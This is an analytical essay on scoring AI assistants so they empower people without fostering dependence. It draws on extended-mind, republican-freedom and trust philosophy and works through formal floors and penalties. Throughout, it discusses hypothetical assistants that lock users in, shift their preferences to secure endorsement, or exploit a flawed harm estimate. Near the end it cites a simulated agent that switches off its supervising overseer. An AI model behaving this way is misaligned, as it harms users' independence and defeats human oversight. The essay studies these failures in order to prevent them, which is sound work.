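Clark and Chalmers would object to removing Otto's notebook to test what he can do by himself. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind, so anyone who removes it is testing a different system that lacks part of Otto.

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in one's head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit. If an implant in the brain turned the shape, we would call the process thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to judge the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

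They then compare Otto with Inga, who remembers the museum's address. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the address was in her memory, where she could use it. Otto's notebook serves the same purpose for him, so they conclude that he also believed this before he looked up the address.

Gertler, another philosopher, separates the claim about thinking from the claim about beliefs and calls the second more contentious. The case against removal doesn't depend on the second claim. Even if a sentence in a notebook isn't a belief, the notebook may belong to the system whose abilities we want to measure. Whether we count the notebook as part of Otto or part of his surroundings affects his unaided empowerment but not his assisted empowerment, which includes the notebook's help either way.

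Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy with the objection that a person's real abilities are the ones she always has with her, and that a notebook or calculator is an extra. But they think it supports a requirement of reliable access, not a boundary at the skin. An engineer may carry a slide rule everywhere, and the brain isn't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep, get drunk and suffer injuries. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but he still has his beliefs there, just as Inga still has hers when she sleeps. If the notebook were often missing when he needed it, the argument would fail.

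In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook count as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They think it is debatable whether the last feature is required.

Reliable access is a poor safeguard against lock-in. After the assistant has fitted its private locks, the person uses it for every door, it always answers, and she acts on its answers without hesitation. By the first three features, there is a good case for counting it as part of her, but it has those features because it made itself indispensable. A rule that exempted an aid from removal once someone relied on it enough would encourage assistants to make people dependent on them, which the baseline is meant to discourage.

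A stricter condition would require that the person has already accepted the information. Her own notes, stored by an assistant, could meet that condition, but advice the assistant will generate tomorrow could not, because she hasn't considered it yet. Clark and Chalmers don't insist on this requirement, and they allow that other people can hold parts of one's mind too. Their examples include a spouse, an accountant and a waiter who remembers one's favourite meals.

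Even if Otto's notebook is part of him, it is useful to know how he would manage without it. An optician covers one eye to test the other, though both belong to the patient. I would therefore keep the test of unaided empowerment, but describe its result as a measure of how fragile a person's abilities are rather than of which abilities are truly hers.

The argument also makes withdrawal more serious. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. On that view, a company that deleted a user's only record of her life would injure her as well as end a service.

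### Options that depend on someone's goodwill

Unlike Otto's notebook, an assistant can refuse to help, and its owner can make it refuse. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that such a power reduces a person's freedom even if nobody ever uses it. He draws on a republican tradition in which the slave of a kind master is still a slave. In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit also says that a free person needs open doors and no doorkeeper with the power to close them. By that standard, the person in the building is not free after lock-in, even with 32 open doors, because the assistant has the power to close them.

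This demand differs from a low chance of failure. Using E(s; π) again for her empowerment when the assistant follows policy π, the two standards are:

- probability: the average of E(s; π), with each policy weighted by how likely the assistant is to follow it
- robustness: the smallest E(s; π) among all the policies that the assistant could choose

Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the assistant will refuse all of a person's requests. After lock-in, her average empowerment is 4.999995 bits and her minimum is 0. A kinder assistant would raise the average but not the minimum, because it could still refuse. A breakdown differs from a refusal because nobody chooses it. A perfectly reliable assistant may therefore be a person's master, even though a pair of spectacles that keeps breaking is not.

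The smallest value depends on what the assistant can do. If it can neither change the locks from now on nor stand in her way, the worst it can do is refuse to help, so the smallest value equals her unaided empowerment. Pettit's view therefore gives a reason to care about unaided empowerment even when the assistant will almost certainly keep working. But if the assistant can still change every lock, the smallest value is 0 for all five courses of action. Heitzig and Potham's assumption of a hostile robot has the same weakness.

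The word "arbitrary" makes the demand less extreme. A surgeon could do terrible things to an unconscious patient, but colleagues, consent rules and courts limit what the surgeon can do with impunity. One could likewise count only the policies the assistant could follow without anyone stopping it. An off-switch the person can reach, or a neighbour with a second set of keys, would then improve her score without changing how the assistant normally behaves.

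Some philosophers reject the demand for robustness. According to Goldwater, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer treat unfreedom as a matter of probability, and concede that a slave's exposure to interference then depends on how likely the interference is. Pettit doesn't accept this. Critics reply that robustness asks too much, because it implies that a general who could seize power makes everyone in the country less free, however loyal the general is. The probability view is more plausible when people can estimate the probabilities well. That is hard to do for an assistant still in training, because the developer is still trying to shape its future conduct.

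Morgan Luck questions whether domination by an AI would be bad at all. In *Super-AI* (Charles Sturt University), Luck argues that if it were bad, it would not be because people lost freedom, provided the AI was the right kind of agent, one that would give people as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere for the right reasons. This may be true of an ideal agent, but a developer choosing a training score can't assume the AI will be one, because the score is supposed to help produce a good agent.

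### Trust as accepted vulnerability

If robustness meant avoiding all vulnerability, it would also rule out trust. As a first approximation, Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but unexpected ill will. Trust differs from mere reliance. After someone poisons food in the local shop, customers may still have to buy food there and may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They rely on the shop without trusting it as they used to.

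Baier describes trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion about how to look after it. People need this arrangement because nobody can look after everything they care about, including their own health, but it requires letting helpers get close enough to do harm.

Discretion adds a further risk because it can hide abuse. A plumber who does bad work can pass it off as an honest judgement. But discretion also makes help good. Baier recalls mail carriers in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who took an interest in people's postcards. They could have used what they read for blackmail, but knowing her plans also let them deliver her mail to her new address without instructions.

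A score that penalized every way the assistant could harm the person would also penalize most of the ways it could help her. An assistant that can open her office at night can also let in a thief. One that knows where she keeps her medicine can fetch it in an emergency, but can also hide it. The safest assistant by this standard would have no keys, knowledge or discretion, and would be useless to her.

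Baier's account also fits someone who drifts into reliance. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explains that accepting vulnerability needn't involve a deliberate choice or any thought of betrayal. The person who stopped carrying keys may never have decided to trust the assistant, and may only have noticed that she hadn't needed them for months.

Choosing to rely on an assistant doesn't excuse every kind of dependence. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has done more than the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. An assistant likewise oversteps if it replaces all the locks when a person asked it to open one door.

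Baier also proposes that a relationship of trust is morally decent if it would survive each side knowing what the other was relying on. Trust usually survives this knowledge if it relies on love or professional pride, but not if it relies on fear or ignorance. If the person learns that the assistant's provider is counting on her having no other way out of the room, she will probably start looking for one, so lock-in fails the test. If she learns that the provider is counting on good service to keep her, she has no reason to leave, so the year without keys passes. The test therefore distinguishes two cases that have the same unaided score over a short horizon.

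Baier acknowledges that the test has limits. People with too little self-respect may accept terrible arrangements even when they know the facts, and the test looks at only two parties, although each has other relationships. It is also unclear whether an AI can have the good will that trust requires. Baier's definition of trust does cover firms, so the person might trust the provider and merely rely on the AI.

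### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and conduct the company wants Claude to have. It describes acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply supply it unless she has said she wants to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

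The coding example shows what this standard adds. Two programmers might have the same assisted, unaided and tool-level empowerment and both ask for finished code, but one wants a working program and the other wants to become a better programmer. Finished code would serve only the first one well, and no baseline computed from what they can do would show this difference.

A simple way to add endorsement to the score is

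score = w − (1 − e) · (w − r)

Here e is 1 if she would, on reflection, endorse the reliance, and the score is then her assisted empowerment. Otherwise e is 0 and the score is her unaided empowerment. If she would endorse service but not lock-in, service scores 4 bits, teaching 3 and lock-in 0. Standardizing scores 5 bits if she would endorse that too, because any shop sells a door-opener. Her spectacles count in full, as does the year without keys if she is happy with it.

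Finding out what e is brings back the guesswork about a person's wishes that empowerment avoids. To know whether she would endorse a reliance, the assistant has to know what she values and how she would weigh convenience against independence after thinking it over. This is usually easier than inferring her goals, since she can answer a direct question about keys without saying which rooms she plans to visit. But the assistant still has to judge her values, and somebody has to decide how much information and time reflection requires.

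A user's immediate approval is weak evidence that she would endorse her reliance on reflection, because Sharma and colleagues found that users gave thumbs-up ratings to disempowering conversations. To reflect properly, she also needs to know what she could do alone, what an ordinary tool would restore and how long recovery would take. The baselines can supply those facts, even when they can't settle what she should think of them.

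Her answer may also depend on when she is asked. Before lock-in she would probably refuse it. A year later she might say that she doesn't mind, because she has got used to it or because the assistant has persuaded her. If the score uses her later opinion, the assistant gains 5 bits by changing her mind. If it uses her earlier opinion, it leaves out any good reasons she has found since, much as Max Harms's comparison of values penalized teaching philosophy. Anthropic's constitution treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable revealing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects that person to be upset on finding out. This resembles Baier's test, and it would catch secret persuasion but not a slow, open change of habit.

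Endorsement would not satisfy Pettit, since a slave who approves of a kind master still has a master. Approval is also not enough under Anthropic's document when people depend on Claude for information. They may reasonably rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking every claim, but the source has to be reliable and their trust has to respond to whether it is. A person who would go on trusting the assistant after it starts to open the wrong doors doesn't meet the second condition, however content she is.

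Her answer may also differ by room. She might be glad to rely on the assistant for the meeting rooms but still insist on her own key to the room where she keeps her medicine. To respect that, the score needs a separate value of e for each room, and the assistant has to learn which rooms matter to her and why.

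## Whether any score can avoid rewarding dependence

Asking what a person would endorse makes the score depend on judgements about her values again. A developer may prefer a score that uses only what the person can do. Under that kind of score, each baseline favours a different course of action in the building. All figures are in bits.

| | Idle | Serve | Teach | Lock in | Standardize | Highest |
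|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted w | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | Lock in, standardize |
| Assisted minus never built, w − n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Lock in, standardize |
| Unaided r | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Teach |
| Default: do nothing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Teach |
| Default: act at random | 2.32 | 2.32 | 3.17 | 1 | 1 | Teach |
| Default: obey requests | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Lock in, standardize |
| Default: first version | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Standardize |
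| Tool-level t | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Standardize |
| 40% weight on failure, 0.6w + 0.4r | 2 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Serve |
| Dependence gap w − r | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Lock in, standardize |

In the five rows where lock-in scores lowest or ties for lowest, serving scores no higher than idling. In every row where serving beats idling, lock-in does too. A weight on failure above 60% would change this, because lock-in would score below idling while serving stayed above it. But the score could still reward a milder kind of lock-in.

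### Two meanings of rewarding dependence

A score might reward dependence by preferring a larger gap w − r. The gap is larger when the AI serves the person than when it idles, but only because she can do more with help. She can do as much alone as before, so the larger gap is no more worrying than owning glasses.

A score might also rank a lower r above a higher one, as assisted empowerment does when it ranks lock-in above idling. This is the more serious sense of rewarding dependence, though it covers some mild cases. For example, with a 40% weight on failure, serving scores higher than teaching even though it leaves her with a lower r. She has lost nothing she had before the assistant arrived, but she has missed a chance to learn.

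### An argument from two premises

The following argument is original, not a published result. It applies to any score F(w, r) that depends only on the person's assisted and unaided empowerment.

The first premise is that help earns credit even if it ends when the assistant leaves. If r stays the same and w rises to w′, then F(w′, r) > F(w, r). The score therefore sometimes rewards a larger gap, because raising w at fixed r widens w − r.

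The second premise is that the score is continuous in r, so a small enough change in r changes the score as little as we like. Any gain in w therefore outweighs a small enough loss of r. To prove this, let m be the amount by which F(w′, r) exceeds F(w, r). By continuity, we can choose a loss ε small enough that lowering r to r − ε reduces the score from F(w′, r) by less than m. F(w′, r − ε) is then still greater than F(w, r), although she can do less alone.

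Suppose the score puts 70% of its weight on r and 30% on w. Lock-in scores only 1.5 bits, well below the 2.6 for service. But suppose the assistant could open the whole building by fitting a private lock to just one of her own doors. She would then have three rooms alone and 32 with help. That scores 2.61, slightly more than service, so the assistant would fit the lock.

The proof shows only that a gain in w can outweigh some loss, and that loss may be tiny. A large enough gain in w can outweigh a loss of any size only if the score also grows without limit as w grows. A weighted average of bits grows this way as long as w has some weight and the assistant can add unlimited rooms.

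### When a large penalty is enough

Balogh (2026) studied a similar limit on penalties in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. In a small simulated world, an agent can bring water to thirsty people or work on its own task. Bringing water earns 3 points. With a penalty of 10 points for leaving someone thirsty, the agent prefers to leave them thirsty when its own task earns more than 13 points. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003. Balogh proves that if the agent's values can lie anywhere between −M and M, a fixed penalty works exactly when it is larger than 2M.

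In the building, w lies between 0 and 5 bits, so a penalty of more than 5 bits for letting r fall below 2 would always be enough. With a penalty of 6 bits and a score of 4 for service, lock-in would again score higher only if it could open more than 1,024 rooms. A developer therefore has to know roughly how much a future assistant could offer before choosing the penalty.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to several goals at once by adding up bounded scores, with weights far enough apart that the less important goals can't outweigh the more important ones. For the building, the score w + 110r would do this. The smallest possible loss of unaided access, from 32 rooms to 31, is about 0.046 bits. That loss lowers the score by just over 5 points, and w can never rise by more than 5. This works only because she either can or can't reach a room. If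 one of her keys could become slightly less reliable, some losses of unaided access would be small enough for a rise in w to outweigh them.

A score that levels off as w grows, such as Heitzig and Potham's −2^(−I), limits the trade-off in another way. Suppose a future without the assistant gets 40% of the weight, and under service she can reach 16 rooms with help and four without. Reducing the four to two always lowers the score, however many rooms the assistant offers in return. Reducing them to three raises the score if she can then reach more than 144 rooms with help.

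Tuning the weight by trial and error is risky. A penalty weight corresponds to an implied constraint, as Lindner and colleagues explain, and a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Something similar can happen with w − λ(w − r). If a designer tries λ = 0.9, then 0.6, then 0.3, the assistant teaches her at the first two values and locks her in at the third. The designer never tests the values between 1/3 and 1/2, where the assistant would have served her.

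### Giving up credit for help, or putting independence first

One way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to reject the first premise and leave w out of the score. But if the score includes only r, the assistant has no reason to open a door for her.

One compromise credits help only up to one bit above what she can do alone, making the score the smaller of w and r + 1. Serving and teaching then score 3 bits each, doing both scores 4, and lock-in scores 1. This ranking is sensible, but the argument still applies below the cap. An assistant that left her with three rooms alone and six with help would score 2.58, compared with 2 for idling.

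Another way to avoid rewarding dependence is to reject continuity and have the assistant compare options by r first, using w only to break ties. This rule rewards help when r is equal, but it never rewards a loss of independence, because the assistant never prefers an option with lower r. If the assistant can combine teaching with service, it does so, because that gives the person 3 bits alone and 4 with help.

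A rule of this kind can't be expressed as a single number to maximize, because it violates the standard decision-theory condition of continuity. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner about preferences that meet the other usual conditions but not continuity. Such preferences require a list of numbers, compared like words in a dictionary, where later entries matter only if the earlier ones are equal. If one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome, followed by how well things go otherwise.

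Giving one goal absolute priority severely limits what can be done for other goals when there is always a little more to do for the first. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, makes this point about theories of justice that put helping people who have too little above any small benefit to people who have enough. Lowering a speed limit by one mile per hour barely inconveniences drivers and prevents a few serious injuries, so such a theory requires it, and then requires the next reduction for the same reason. Because accidents and rare diseases never disappear entirely, society ends up spending everything above the minimum on preventing them.

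The assistant would face the same problem if it could always teach her a little more. Another hour of practice might slightly improve her chance with a difficult lock, so the assistant would never open her office. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a robot won't drive to fetch coffee because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. Even without this problem, exact ties are rare when r is an estimate, so w would hardly ever affect the choice.

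Treating small differences in r as ties would let w matter again, but small losses in r could then add up, as they did when the default was always last month's version. Preventing this requires a fixed reference point, which makes the comparison similar to a floor.

### Setting a floor

The never-built threshold is an example of a floor, a minimum that the assistant must respect while it maximizes w. A floor can apply to r, t or both:

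| Floor | Plans it allows | Plan with the highest w |
|---|---|---|
| r of at least 2 bits | Idle, serve, teach | Serve |
| t of at least 3 bits | Idle, serve, teach, standardize | Standardize |
| Both | Idle, serve, teach | Serve |

Lock-in leaves both r and t at 0, so none of these floors permits it. Standardizing satisfies the second floor, even though she would be shut in one room until an ordinary door-opener arrived. The choice between the floors depends on whether she could safely wait.

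The trade-off argument doesn't apply to a floor, because a floor isn't continuous. When she is exactly at the floor, it rules out any plan that lowers r even slightly, however much the plan raises w.

The floor has to apply to every possible result, not to the average. Shakerinava and colleagues note that when a constraint applies to an average, the best policy may be to randomize. Suppose the assistant teaches and serves her with probability 2/3 and locks her in with probability 1/3. Her average unaided empowerment is exactly 2 bits, so a floor on the average would allow this policy. The policy also scores higher than plain service, with an average w of 4.33 bits against 4.

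The assistant must also look ahead. Balogh describes an agent with two steps left to help a thirsty person whose water is poisoned. If the agent spends the first step on its own task, it does no immediate harm, but it no longer has time to replace the water and then serve it. Similarly, a floor that only has to hold today would permit a lock that stops accepting a person's key next week.

### What a floor costs

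Like the never-built threshold, a floor doesn't protect what the person can do above it. The assistant would take back her extra keys if that let it open 17 rooms for her instead of 16.

Philosophers debate the same feature in sufficientarianism, the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* distinguishes its positive claim, that we have especially weighty reasons to secure enough for everyone, from its negative claim, that no principles of distribution apply above that level. A floor on r can keep the positive claim without the negative one. The assistant could, for example, maximize 0.6w + 0.4r among the plans that meet the floor. Teaching and serving together would then score 3.6 bits, against 3.2 for service alone, and the floor would still rule out lock-in no matter how many rooms lock-in opened.

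Raising the floor whenever she learned something would protect her new skills too, but it would also give the assistant a reason not to teach her. If the assistant might later gain by changing the locks, it would keep more freedom to do so by leaving her with her original four rooms.

Floors can also put pressure on people who choose to let a skill lapse. Suppose one of her four doors has a stiff lock that takes practice to open. She is happy for the assistant to open it and forgets how to do it herself, so her unaided empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. To keep her at a floor of 2 bits, the assistant would have to nag her to practise or refuse to open that door until she did.

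A similar tension arises in the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Its supporters usually want governments to protect people's abilities but let each person decide whether to use them. Claassen (2014), in *Capability Paternalism*, argues that exceptions to this rule could spread, leading governments to promote particular ways of living. The risk seems especially high for skills, because people often keep a skill only by using it.

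According to Claassen, how paternalistic such a theory becomes depends on how high its thresholds are, how many abilities they protect, and how the theory treats losses that people bring on themselves. For the assistant, this suggests a low threshold that protects only her access to essential places, such as the exit and the room with her medicine. Losses she chose could be exempt from it.

That exemption needs care, because the assistant can influence her choices. Comparison with a world where the assistant was never built wouldn't settle whether the exemption applies, since in that world she would have kept opening the stiff lock herself. Someone would have to ask whether she endorses relying on the assistant for that door.

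### A constraint on long-term power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes a constraint that resembles a floor. The robot may pursue another aim, such as helping its current user, but only through permissible actions. An action in state s is permissible if

E[ −2^(−L(s′)) ] ≥ −2^(−P(s)) / (1 − γ)

Here s′ is the next state, P(s) is people's combined power now, L(s′) is their long-term power from the next state on, and γ is the robot's discount factor. In this version, the parameters for aversion to risk and to inequality over time both equal 1. For one person, the left side is again the expected discounted sum of −2^(−I), and the right side is what that sum would be if her power stayed at its current level.

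The calculation assumes that the robot keeps following its own policy, so her power includes the robot's help. If she starts with four rooms, her present level is −1/4 per step. Lock-in gives her 32 rooms on request, which raises her level to −1/32 per step, so the constraint permits lock-in.

A rule against lowering a person's power below its present level can even forbid the assistant from making her independent. Suppose the assistant's help lets her reach 16 rooms, and the calculation of her present power assumes that this help continues. Her present power is then −1/16. If the assistant taught her to reach eight rooms alone and then stopped helping, her power would fall to −1/8, which the rule forbids.

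Adding a chance of failure to the robot's model doesn't reliably fix this. Let q again be the weight on a future without the assistant, and ignore the small chance that the assistant fails while she is on her way to a room. If the starting point is four rooms, the constraint rules out lock-in only when q is above 7/31, or about 23%. If the starting point is service, the constraint rules out continued service for any positive q, because her expected level is −(1 + 3q)/16, which is below −1/16, but it still permits lock-in when q is at most 1/31, or about 3%. According to the paper, related constraints, such as never letting long-term power fall, may be impossible to satisfy.

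Computing both sides of the constraint with the assistant removed works much better. With her original four rooms, the present level is −1/4. Lock-in would lower it to −1, so the constraint forbids it but allows serving and teaching. However, because the constraint still uses an expected value, it also allows a gamble that locks her in with probability up to 1/7 and otherwise teaches her to reach eight rooms.

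When several people are involved, the constraint applies to their combined power, so gains for others can make up for one person's losses. Suppose three people have two options each and the paper's inequality parameter is set to 1. No gain to just one of the others can justify cutting a person to a single option, but giving both of the others more than four options each can. Protecting each person would require a separate constraint for each.

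### Who estimates what she could do alone

While the assistant is working, nobody observes what the person could do without it, so the score has to use an estimate. If that estimate comes from the assistant's own model, errors in the model can make the floor ineffective.

Optimization makes such errors more damaging, because the assistant searches for the plan that looks best. Suppose 20 possible plans would increase w by taking her below the floor. If the model has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, and the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that it approves at least one. The assistant then chooses that plan over those that don't take her below the floor, because it offers more help.

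In the training method of Ellis and colleagues, a language model judges what text is predictable enough for the assistant to write, so the estimate can depend on which model makes it. A stronger judge would probably find more of the same program predictable and leave less of it to the programmer, even though her skill hadn't changed.

The list of possible goals can also distort the score. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that some goals may come in many more variations than others, and that the list can be manipulated. If the room she is locked into has four shelves and reaching each one is listed as a separate goal, her unaided empowerment is 2 bits, and lock-in passes the floor. The paper also warns that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour. Here, such a model would overestimate what she can do alone.

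Evidence from simulations supports keeping the estimate separate from the assistant's reward. Balogh gave agents a faulty rule about which actions harm people, too cautious in one place and incomplete in another. Agents that corrected the rule using only what happened to the people affected fixed both faults. Agents that also learned it from their own reward fixed the excessive caution but exploited the gap in four of five runs. The simulated worlds were very simple, so the numbers may not carry over to real assistants, but an assistant that could adjust its own estimate of r would have the same incentive.

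An independent estimate would need its own data and its own model, one that isn't trained by the assistant's reward. The most direct data come from drills in which someone removes the assistant and sees what the person can do. The tester should choose the dates and doors at random. If the drill were always on a Monday, the assistant could make sure she had her keys every Monday and neglect them for the rest of the week. Random tests can find a newly locked door fairly quickly. If the tester tries one of her four doors at random each month, the chance of missing the locked one for a whole year is about 3%.

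Drills can't replace forecasts, since a drill detects lock-in only after it has happened. Drills are mainly useful for checking whether the independent model's forecasts are accurate enough to use for vetoing plans in advance. Where a drill would be unsafe, as with an insulin pump, the tester would have to use a simulation or test the backup instead.

The measuring system needs protection as well. In one of Balogh's simulations, the agent could switch off the supervisor that was teaching it not to harm people. When the reward for helping was too small compared with the reward for its own task, the agent switched off the supervisor instead of breaking the rule. A floor on r wouldn't by itself stop an assistant from locking out the tester, because r doesn't count the tester's rooms.
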